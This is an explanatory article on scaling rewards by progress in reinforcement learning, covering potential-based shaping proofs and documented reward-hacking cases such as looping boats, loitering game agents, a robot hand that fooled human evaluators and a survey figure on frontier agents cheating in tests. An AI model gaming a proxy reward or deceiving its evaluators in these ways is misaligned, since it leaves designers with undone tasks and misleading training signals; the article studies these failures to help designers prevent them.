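# Scaling rewards by progress in reinforcement learning, and how well it resists reward hacking

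## What does it mean to scale a reward by progress?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a designer writes a rule that turns events into a numerical reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect more of it. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots. Many tasks give a reward only at the very end, so designers often scale the reward by progress, which means making it depend on how far the program has got. They may add a bonus for getting closer, multiply the reward by a factor that varies along the way, or change its size near the finish. These methods can speed up learning a great deal, but they can also teach the wrong thing, because a program that is rewarded well for being nearly done may have reason never to finish.

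### A corridor with five cells

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, illustrates the basic terms. The *agent*, the program that learns, starts in cell 0, and its goal is to reach cell 4. The agent's current cell is the *state*. On each step the agent picks an *action*: move left, move right or stay put. (Moving left in cell 0 leaves it where it is.) Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, such as "always move right" or "choose at random". When the agent reaches cell 4, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends, which makes cell 4 a *terminal state*. Every other step gives a reward of 0. This is the *task reward*, which defines what the agent should achieve.

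The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns its reward on the fourth step, for a return of 0.99³, or about 0.970. An agent that takes one step back needs six steps and gets 0.99⁵, about 0.951. An agent that never arrives gets 0. The best policy is therefore to move right in every cell. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that wandered for a thousand steps before arriving would get the same return as one that went straight to the goal.

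The *progress estimate* P(s) is a number that represents how much of the task is done in state s. In the corridor, it is the cell number divided by 4, so its possible values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

### Why a reward at the goal alone is slow to learn from

The agent has to reach the goal by chance before the task reward can teach it anything. An agent that chooses among its three actions at random needs only 30 steps on average to reach cell 4. If the goal were at cell 100, the average would rise to 15,150 steps, and every reward before the last step would be zero. The corridor is also an easy case, because a wrong move wastes only a little time. If a task required the right choice out of three on 20 steps in a row, and any mistake sent the agent back to the start, a random agent would need about 3.5 billion attempts on average to succeed once.

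Even then, the agent has a single reward and many actions that might have led to it, including some steps in the wrong direction. Working out which actions deserve the credit is the *credit assignment* problem. The simplest learning methods pass reward information backward roughly one cell at a time, so after the first success the agent values moving right in cell 3 but not yet in cell 0. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the same problem in robots. A success signal at the end shows whether the robot completed the task, but not whether a given movement advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work.

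How much a model learns from an all-or-nothing reward depends heavily on how often it succeeds at the start. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model to solve puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, its success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle of joining coloured dots with paths that must not cross, the rate only went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and when all of them fail, they get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The two puzzles differ in other ways too, but these results are what we would expect from this method. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can solve whole puzzles.

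### Where estimates of progress come from

Distance is the obvious source. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, computes progress as the share of the starting distance that the robot has covered, held between 0 and 1:

P(s) = (d₀ − d(s)) / d₀

Here d₀ is the distance at the start and d(s) is the current distance. With d₀ = 4, the formula gives the corridor's cell number divided by 4.

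The choice of distance matters more than the formula. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Prior Knowledge-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation*, trained an agent in simulation to steer a guidewire, the thin wire along which surgeons slide a catheter, through a model of the veins of the liver. With straight-line distance to the target, the agent succeeded in none of 50 trials. With the length of the shortest path through the vessels, it succeeded in 98%, and in 100% once the researchers had also simplified the state. Vessels bend, so a wire on the correct branch may have to move away from the target for a while. Straight-line distance counts those steps as lost progress, and it counts steps down a wrong branch as progress if that branch points toward the target. The gap between 0% and 98% is too large to be luck, but the exact percentages mean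 little elsewhere because the experiment used one vessel model and one target.

When a task has no natural distance to measure, a designer can list subtasks and count those completed. Hahsler's university lecture *Reward Engineering* gives picking up a key and opening a door as examples of milestones, each earning a small one-time reward. *Fiatlux* combines a list of subtasks with distance. Its bonuses range from 2 for putting the ladder in place to 10 for full success, and the robot receives each one only on the first step when the subtask is complete. A bulb stays in its socket once it is there, so giving the bonus on every step while it is in place would reward the robot for delaying the rest of the job.

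Neither approach works well for folding a shirt, so designers turn to trained models. Zhang and colleagues describe several kinds of training data for them. One is video of successful demonstrations, in which later frames are assumed to be closer to completion. Another is human judgement, where people sketch a rough curve of how well a recording is going or pick the better of two clips. Some methods skip this training and ask a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to score the scene directly. Others have a language model write the reward as computer code. The output may be a score, a change between two moments, a ranking or a program, and anything other than a score must be converted before it can serve as P(s). A single image may also not show how much of the task is done, since a closed drawer looks the same before and after the robot puts the spoon in. Outside toy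 problems, P(s) is an estimate and has errors.

### Three ways to use the estimate

Write r for the task reward on a step from state s to state s′, and r′ for the reward on which the agent actually trains. Adding a term to r goes by the name of *reward shaping*:

r′ = r + β · F(s, s′)

β sets the weight of the extra term, and F depends on progress. F can be the level of progress, P(s′), or its increase, P(s′) − P(s). For a robot arm that has to reach around pillars, *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a bonus for any reduction in distance but no matching penalty for an increase, so that the bonus does not discourage detours. Another version discounts the new progress before subtracting the old, giving γP(s′) − P(s). Here P is called a *potential*, usually written Φ(s), and the method is called *potential-based shaping*. *Event2Reward*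 (2026) uses this method to reward robots, with β = 1 and a potential of zero in terminal states. Including γ matters because a 1999 theorem shows that, under certain conditions, this version leaves the best policy unchanged.

With β = 1, the corridor would pay these amounts on top of the task reward:

| Move | Level | Increase | Increase, never below 0 | Discounted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
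| Cell 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2475 |
| Cell 1 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2450 |
| Cell 2 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2425 |
| Cell 2 back to 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.2525 |
| Staying in cell 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.0075 |

The last three columns barely differ while the agent moves forward, but they diverge when it steps back or stands still. The zero point of the reward matters too. The robot arm also receives minus its distance to the goal on every step, which is a reward for the level of progress with a constant subtracted. Under that scheme, an agent standing in cell 3 of the corridor would receive -1 per step instead of 0.75, so it would have an incentive to end the episode.

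*Multiplicative scaling* multiplies the reward by a positive factor that depends on the state:

r′ = w(s) · r

With w(s) = 1 + P(s), the reward for stepping from cell 3 to the goal becomes 1.75. The reward for every earlier step is still 0, since any multiple of zero is zero. Multiplication therefore cannot make a rare reward frequent, and it helps on the way to the goal only if the agent already receives some reward there. The guidewire agent of Yang and colleagues receives such intermediate rewards whenever an insertion or retraction brings the tip closer to the target than ever before. The size of each reward is the share of the way covered, so a new record near the target brings a larger reward than one near the entry point. That factor depends on the best distance so far, not on the current state alone. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026)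 multiplies an exploration bonus by a positive factor that a neural network computes for each state.

*Threshold-based scaling* changes the size of the reward when progress passes a set level τ. In the abrupt version, w(s) is 1 as long as P(s) is below τ and some other number from there on. A smooth version replaces the jump with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 whose steepness depends on a number k:

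σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (P(s) − τ)))

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, set τ = 0.7 and k = 10 by default. They estimate progress by comparing what the robot's camera sees with a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", after a pretrained network has turned both into lists of numbers. Their reward is

r′ = r_base + 0.5 · σ(s) · (1 + ΔP)

where r_base is an ordinary payment for progress and ΔP is the progress made on the latest step, or zero if there was none. In the corridor σ would be about 0.01 in cell 1, 0.12 in cell 2 and 0.62 in cell 3, so the bonus is close to nothing for the first half of the way and then switches on. The purpose is to strengthen the pull towards the goal in the last stretch. Real rewards mix the three forms freely, and here a threshold controls the size of an added term.

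### Fixed rules and revised rules

All these payments vary as the agent moves, which makes it tempting to think that the reward rule is changing. Often it is not. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, draws the line at the numbers inside the rule, collectively θ. If θ stays fixed, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 pays the same in the first episode and in the ten-thousandth, and payments differ only because cells differ. A revised rule changes θ itself as information comes in during training:

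r′ₖ = r + F(s, s′; θₖ),  θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, new information)

Here k counts the revisions and U is the procedure that makes them. The same step might earn a reward of 0.25 early in training and 0.1 later. Bahrpeyma uses the word "dynamic" only for this case.

*Event2Reward* uses a fixed rule by that test, because the trained network that estimates progress stays frozen while the robot learns its policy. The exploration factor in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* is not fixed, because its network keeps learning alongside the agent. That network raises the factor in states that tend to come before high task rewards. Some systems fit both categories, such as a planner that refines its beliefs about the world and recomputes the potential from them. The distinction matters because the 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, so one that changes needs a separate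 argument.

### Adding to the task reward or replacing it

A designer who adds a term F to the task reward r can still measure performance by r alone. For example, one can train the corridor agent on r + F, then ignore F and count how often the agent reaches cell 4. Replacing the task reward with a *reward model*, a trained network that scores states, actions or answers, removes this separate measure.

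Language models are the main example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model is then trained to raise the predicted score, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Nobody can write down the true reward for a helpful answer, so the score serves as a *proxy reward*, which is the reward the agent trains on and may differ from what the designer wants. For this reason, Bahrpeyma holds that after a reward is replaced, the question of whether the change preserves the best policy for the original task has no defined answer unless an explicit construction links the new reward to that task.

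In practice, the distinction can be unclear. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) adds learned progress to a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. This looks like simple addition, but on a real robot an automatic check has to detect when the task is finished, and that check can also be wrong.

A task reward with an added progress term is also a proxy, and an agent can score well on a proxy without doing the task. This is *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, which Wang and colleagues describe as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while bypassing or degrading the intended objective. It requires no malice or insight, only a learning process that optimises the reward. Suppose the agent in the corridor receives a reward equal to its level of progress on every step. In cell 3, it then collects 0.75 per step for as long as it stays there, and the one move that would complete the task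 would also stop these rewards.

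## How do agents exploit rewards for progress?

Agents exploit progress rewards in three main ways. In *cycling*, an agent repeats a loop of states that gives a net positive reward each time. In *loitering*, it stays in a high-reward state instead of finishing the task. It can also inflate the progress estimate, P(s), without advancing the task. Cycling and loitering work even if P(s) is perfectly accurate, because the flaw is in how the designer turned progress into reward. Inflating the estimate works because P(s) is wrong in some states that the agent can reach.

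### Cycling

In an early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Klassen (2016) in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned rewards on the roughly half of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

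The same thing happens in the corridor if each forward step pays 0.25, steps back cost nothing, and reaching the goal still earns the task reward of 1. Take an agent in cell 2 with γ = 0.99. If it moves to cell 3, back to cell 2 and so on forever, it collects 0.25 on every second step:

0.25 + 0.25γ² + 0.25γ⁴ + … = 0.25 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 12.6

If it finishes, it gets two forward payments and the task reward:

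0.25 + γ · (0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.49

The best policy under this reward therefore never reaches the goal. The designer could make finishing yield more than looping by raising the task reward above about 12.2, but that threshold depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, finishing already yields slightly more (1.38 versus 1.32), while with γ = 0.999, looping yields 125. Long tasks need a discount factor close to 1, since otherwise the reward at the end hardly counts, but looping also yields the most at such values.

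Without discounting, an agent can collect more reward by repeatedly making and undoing progress than by finishing the task, however large the fixed reward for finishing. In an example from Klassen's lecture, every step gives a reward of -1, a step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step forward and one step back nets 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough can collect more than 100. Potential-based shaping removes this gain by subtracting the progress reward when the agent steps back.

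In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which contains the theorem on potentials, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace such failures to rewards that do not come from a potential. They describe a soccer-playing agent that received a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. A touch is progress only if a pass or a shot follows, but the agent received the same reward whether or not one did.

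The most famous case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The paper describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for advancing around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

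Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That fairly describes their purpose, since they lead players along the course. But unlike in the bicycle experiment, the points were the agent's entire reward, so it lost no reward by ignoring the finish line.

A 2019 benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, measured by how much health or shields the units lost. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents learned to wear the shields down, wait for them to recover and attack again, instead of destroying the units.

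Both loops depend on objects that reappear, either the targets or the shields. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to go in circles if the track had no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets. A designer therefore cannot judge a progress reward from its formula alone. One-time bonuses such as those in *Fiatlux* prevent this kind of loop if the program records which bonuses it has already given.

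### Loitering

If each step in the corridor pays the level of progress, an agent that stands in cell 3 forever collects

0.75 + 0.75γ + 0.75γ² + … = 0.75 / (1 − γ) = 75

If the agent moves on to the goal, it gets 1 for the progress in cell 4 and 1 for the task, a total of 2. The task reward would have to exceed 74 for finishing to be the better choice. Lowering the discount factor protects less against standing in cell 3 than against cycling. Finishing beats the loop between cells 2 and 3 if γ is below about 0.9, but it beats standing in cell 3 only if γ is below 0.625.

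If the episode did not end at the goal, the agent could stay in cell 4 and collect 1 per step. Moving there would then be worth about 100, so the agent would do it. The agent in cell 3 is easy to mistake for a nearly successful one because it walks straight towards the goal, stops one step short and holds its progress at 75%. A designer who followed only the average level of progress might conclude that it needs a little more training, but that would only reinforce stopping in cell 3.

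In the documented cases, agents settled wherever rewards kept coming, which was not necessarily just short of the goal, as in the corridor. One case comes from NetHack, a text-based dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for that learns nothing, so researchers usually train agents on the game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Going deeper would also have earned points, but it risked death, which ends the game and its rewards.

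The programmer Peter Whidden trained another agent to play *Pokémon Red*, a game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before winning the first badge. To encourage exploration, Whidden's program stored the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever a new screen differed enough from all of them. This worked at first, and the agent soon left the starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters produced an endless supply of new screens. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. He had used novelty as a substitute for progress, and it failed in the same way as the level of progress does in cell 3, because the agent could collect the reward without going anywhere.

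The soccer agent's behavior resembles both exploits. It repeated a short loop of touching the ball and letting go, but it appeared to stay in one place. The difference between looping and staying still matters mainly when choosing a fix. A penalty for moving backward would stop the bicycle exploit, but it would not affect an agent in cell 3 that never moves.

### Fooling the progress estimate

The standard example of a learned reward going wrong involves a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. In 2017, researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of the hand and asked which clip came closer to the goal. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its output. People saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Krakovna and colleagues write that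 this fooled the human evaluator, while Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write that it tricked the reward model. Both descriptions are true if the reward model learned the people's mistakes. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

More training data of the same kind would not have helped much, because the clips lacked the information the evaluators needed. Robots that estimate progress from one camera image face a similar risk, since a hand in front of a cup and a hand around a cup can look almost the same.

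A hand-written measure can fail in this way too. In another 2017 experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, which rises when the block is placed on another. The agent instead turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without the harder job of picking the block up and placing it. Here the measurement was accurate, but height was a poor measure of progress in stacking.

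In 2022, OpenAI researchers took a network that had learned to play Minecraft by imitating human players in online videos, and trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. The agent exploited a glitch in the inventory. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears without being made. The player cannot use this phantom item, but the reward function counted it as real. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table this way, but then had no usable table for making a pickaxe.

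Unlike standing in cell 3, this exploit cut the agent off from larger rewards later. When the researchers started instead from a version of the network that had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, where players reliably make tables and simple tools, the problem did not appear. They think this agent already knew the intended route well enough to reach the later rewards, which were much larger than those from the phantom items. If that is right, a designer can make some exploits unattractive by helping the agent reach the parts of the task that depend on real progress. This would not help in the corridor, where the loop or the high-reward cell yields more than everything that follows.

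### When the task reward is the weak point

An agent may also exploit the check for success rather than the progress estimate. In 2024, researchers built a reward model from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in NetHack, and used it to train agents to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agents passed the success check in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods. But according to Dharna and colleagues, they stayed on the first level, where they killed and ate a yellow mould and began to hallucinate. Hallucinating in NetHack makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted it.

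The learned progress reward probably contributed only by making the agent a better explorer. The researchers suggest this too, since agents with weaker exploration had never found the trick. The fault was in the task reward, which a guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged can't fix. If eating mould is the easiest way to earn the task reward, shaping with that guarantee preserves the behaviour.

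The StarCraft benchmark had a similar problem even in experiments with no shaping reward, because removing the progress reward removed only one way to cheat. The agents' rewards kept rising, and the researchers thought that training was going well. They then looked at the behaviour and found that the agents were leaving the area in which the benchmark controlled them, which let the game's built-in AI take over and fight the battle for them.

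### How widespread is the problem?

Skalse and colleagues give a precise definition that covers all these cases. Write J₁ for the expected return under the proxy reward and J₂ for the expected return under the true one. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the corridor, suppose policy π finishes from cell 2 and policy π′ cycles. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return from 1.49 to 12.6 and lowers the task return from 0.99 to 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, almost every proxy is hackable. The exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases in which one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. This standard is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable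 if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never lead from one to the other.

Skalse and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which researchers built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five of them. In some experiments, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising. A designer who watched only the training reward would have had no warning. Neither these results, which come from researchers who set out to study the problem, nor collections of anecdotes can show how often reward hacking happens in ordinary projects.

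Krakovna and colleagues argue that the risk grows as learning algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find intricate exploits that a poorer one misses. The hallucinating NetHack agents fit this view, but the Minecraft agents suggest that skill at the real task can also make an agent less likely to take a shortcut.

The cases above date from 1998 to 2024, but models released today still cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026 it listed a rate of 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios, and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both figures come from tests rather than real use, and they do not show which training rewards, if any, taught the models to cheat.

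## When does a reward for progress leave the best policy unchanged?

A reward for progress leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment if it is potential-based, that is, if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with a fixed potential Φ that is zero wherever an episode ends. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that rewards of this form have *policy invariance*, meaning that the same policies are optimal with and without them. They also proved that every other form of added reward goes wrong in at least one environment. Φ does not have to be accurate. A poor estimate of progress can slow learning down, but it cannot change which policy is best.

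### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With later rewards discounted, its extra rewards over these three steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Mathematicians call a sum that collapses in this way *telescoping*, and after N steps it comes to

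γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The states in between cancel, so the sum doesn't depend on the route. If the episode ended in s_N, then Φ(s_N) is zero and so is the first term. If the episode never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term as long as Φ is bounded. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it doesn't choose where it starts. This holds on every possible run, so it also holds on average when the agent or the environment behaves randomly.

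The same reasoning applies to single decisions. Write Q(s, a) for the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Any run that begins in s collects extra rewards of −Φ(s), whatever the first action, so the new values are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that this amount is the same whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, optimal or not. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best return with shaping therefore falls exactly 0.01 short without it. This is reassuring because training seldom finds the exact optimum.

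### The corridor with a potential

In the corridor, let Φ equal P in cells 0 to 3 and zero at the goal, with γ = 0.99. The step into the goal then pays −0.75 on top of the task reward, and the discounted sum of all four forward payments is

0.2475 + 0.99 × 0.2450 + 0.99² × 0.2425 − 0.99³ × 0.75 = 0

which is −Φ for cell 0, as the proof requires. The two exploits from the corridor now look like this:

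| Start and behaviour | Extra rewards | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, finish | −0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cell 3, stand still forever | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Cell 2, finish | −0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Cell 2, alternate between cells 2 and 3 forever | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

An agent that stands in cell 3 loses 0.0075 per step, for a discounted total of 0.0075 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.75. An agent that alternates between cells 2 and 3 gains 0.2425 for each step forward and loses 0.255 for each step back, so it loses about 0.01 per round trip. Single steps in a loop can still bring a large reward, but the loop as a whole cannot. When the reward for each step was the level of progress, standing in cell 3 yielded 75 and finishing only 2. Now finishing beats never finishing by 1 from cell 3 and by 0.99 from cell 2, the same margins as under the task reward alone.

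An agent in cell 3 loses 0.75 in total either way, all at once if it finishes and a little at a time if it stays. The −0.75 on the last step therefore doesn't make finishing worse than staying. Even a task reward of 0.1 makes finishing the better choice, at −0.65 against −0.75.

Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent loses no reward by standing in cell 3. If the task reward is 0.5, an agent that walks to cell 3 and stops there keeps 0.75, while one that finishes ends up with 0.5. Klassen lists the condition that excludes this case, which is that every policy must eventually reach the terminal state when γ = 1. The corridor violates this condition because the agent can stay in cell 3 forever.

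### Why the potential must be zero where an episode ends

If the potential is not zero in the state where an episode ends, shaping adds an extra γᴺΦ(s_N) to the agent's return, which depends on where and when the agent stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an exit with a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Another leads to an exit with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first action yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent takes the exit with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. If both exits have a potential of zero, the actions yield 0 and 100, and the agent correctly chooses the second.

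Ng and colleagues ruled out extra rewards only for steps that start in a goal state. Grześ observes that this doesn't address the problem, because the reward for the step into the goal already includes the goal's potential.

This mistake can go unnoticed in the corridor. There is a single exit, so leaving the potential there at P = 1 only adds to the reward for arriving, and moving right remains the best policy. But the mistake changes the best policy if the designer instead adds 0.02 to the reward on every step, wherever the agent goes. This is shaping with Φ = −2 in every cell, including the goal, since 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. It would not change the best policy in a task without an end. In the corridor, however, an agent in cell 3 gets 1.02 if it finishes and 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 if it stands still forever. Setting Φ = 0 at the goal would raise the return for finishing to 3.

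Omitting the extra reward on the last step doesn't fix the problem, and Grześ, who suggested it in earlier work, now rejects it. The sum of extra rewards then ends one state earlier, which leaves over the potential of the state before the exit instead of the potential of the exit itself.

Time limits create terminal states too. Suppose an episode in the corridor lasts at most ten steps, and the task reward is only 0.5. The goal has a potential of zero, but cell 3 keeps its potential of 0.75 even when time runs out there. An agent that waits in cell 3 until the end then gets 0.99¹⁰ × 0.75, about 0.68, while one that goes straight to the goal gets 0.99³ × 0.5, about 0.49. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero for whichever state a run stops in. That state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

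### Other forms are safe only in some environments

The second half of the theorem is that any added reward that does not come from a potential will change the best policy in at least one environment, defined by its rules of movement and task reward. The same reward may do no harm in other environments. As Bahrpeyma points out, the theorem does not mean that all useful shaping rewards must come from potentials.

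The plain increase in progress illustrates this well, because it differs from potential-based shaping only by a missing γ:

P(s′) − P(s) = [γP(s′) − P(s)] + (1 − γ)P(s′)

A designer who forgets the γ therefore also rewards the agent at each step for its level of progress, by 1% of P when γ = 0.99. This is harmless in the corridor, where moving right is still the best action in every cell.

In a different building, a side door at the start leads in one step to a dead end separated from the goal only by a wall, so a distance sensor there reads P = 0.9. The real route takes 100 steps, and P stays at 0 until the last of them. Under the task reward, the real route is worth 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, and the dead end is worth nothing. With the plain increase added, the real route is worth 0.74, but stepping into the dead end earns 0.9, so the best policy is to go there and stay. With the discounted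 difference, the agent gains 0.891 for stepping in and then loses 0.009 on every step it remains, and these discounted losses eventually cancel the gain.

The general proof constructs a trap of this kind for any F that is not a difference of potentials. For any such F, there must be two routes from one state to another with different totals of extra reward. If the totals differ by 1, the proof can place a task reward of 0.5 on the route with the lower total and none on the other. The task reward alone then favours the first route, but adding F makes the second better by 0.5.

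A designer who deals with a single known environment has more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out every change of reward that keeps the optimal policies in a given environment. A new reward r′ qualifies if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

average of [r′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

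for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under the old reward. Ψ(s) is then the value of state s under the new reward. The condition lets a designer reduce the reward for a wrong action by any amount. A fine of 5 for every move to the left, for example, keeps the best policy in the corridor, although no potential produces it. But the designer has to know in advance that moving left is always wrong. If somebody moved the goal to the other end, the same fine would keep the agent from ever going there.

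*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a simple test for when the environment is known but the task reward is undecided. One sets the task reward to zero and compares the returns of all policies. If they are equal, the added reward preserves the optimal policies for any task reward chosen later. The fine fails this test because a policy that never moves left has a higher return than one that does. Potential-based shaping passes, and the table for the corridor shows that its extra rewards depend only on the starting cell.

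*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves both halves of the theorem for games with several agents, with the set of Nash equilibria in place of the best policy. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Each agent may have its own potential, so a designer could guide two robots in different ways without creating or removing an equilibrium. The potentials again have to be zero in terminal states.

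### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping does the same job as a good set of starting values, as Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved for a standard method called Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [reward + γ · (highest entry for s′) − Q(s, a)]

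The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Wiewiora compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose table values start higher by Φ(s).

Suppose α = 0.5 and the first step is from cell 2 to cell 3. The agent with shaping starts with a table of zeros and receives 0.2425, so its entry rises from 0 to 0.12125. The agent without shaping receives no reward, but its entry starts at 0.5 and the discounted value of the next cell is 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.7425. The difference between these is also 0.2425, so the entry rises to 0.62125. The two agents' entries still differ by 0.5. Wiewiora shows by induction that this difference stays the same after every later update, provided that both agents have the same experiences.

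They will also behave alike, because most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the entries for a state. These rules include always taking the action with the highest entry, and the most common ways of adding random exploration. The equivalence gives another reason to set the potential to zero at the goal. No rewards follow the end of an episode, so the value of a terminal state is zero from the start.

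For a small table of values, Wiewiora advises initializing the values with Φ and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping may still be useful for a neural network, which has no table to fill in, but Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence between shaping and initialization may not hold there.

If shaping is a first guess at the values, the ideal potential Φ(s) is the true value of each state. Klassen notes that all values under the shaped reward then become zero. In the corridor, the true values of cells 0 to 3 are about 0.970, 0.980, 0.990 and 1. With these as potentials, a move to the right always gives a total reward of 0. In cell 2, standing still gives about −0.01 and moving left about −0.02, so the agent can recognise a wrong move after one step instead of waiting for the reward at the goal.

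Policy invariance doesn't guarantee fast learning, and a bad first guess slows learning down. In the building with the dead end, the agent's table would start with a value of 0.9 there. If the agent stands still, each update lowers the estimate by at most 1%, so it could take dozens of visits to learn that the place is worthless. Starting values that are too low can be worse. Wiewiora cites earlier results that such an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In environments without randomness, starting values that are too high avoid this problem, because every action the agent tries loses value and untried actions then look better.

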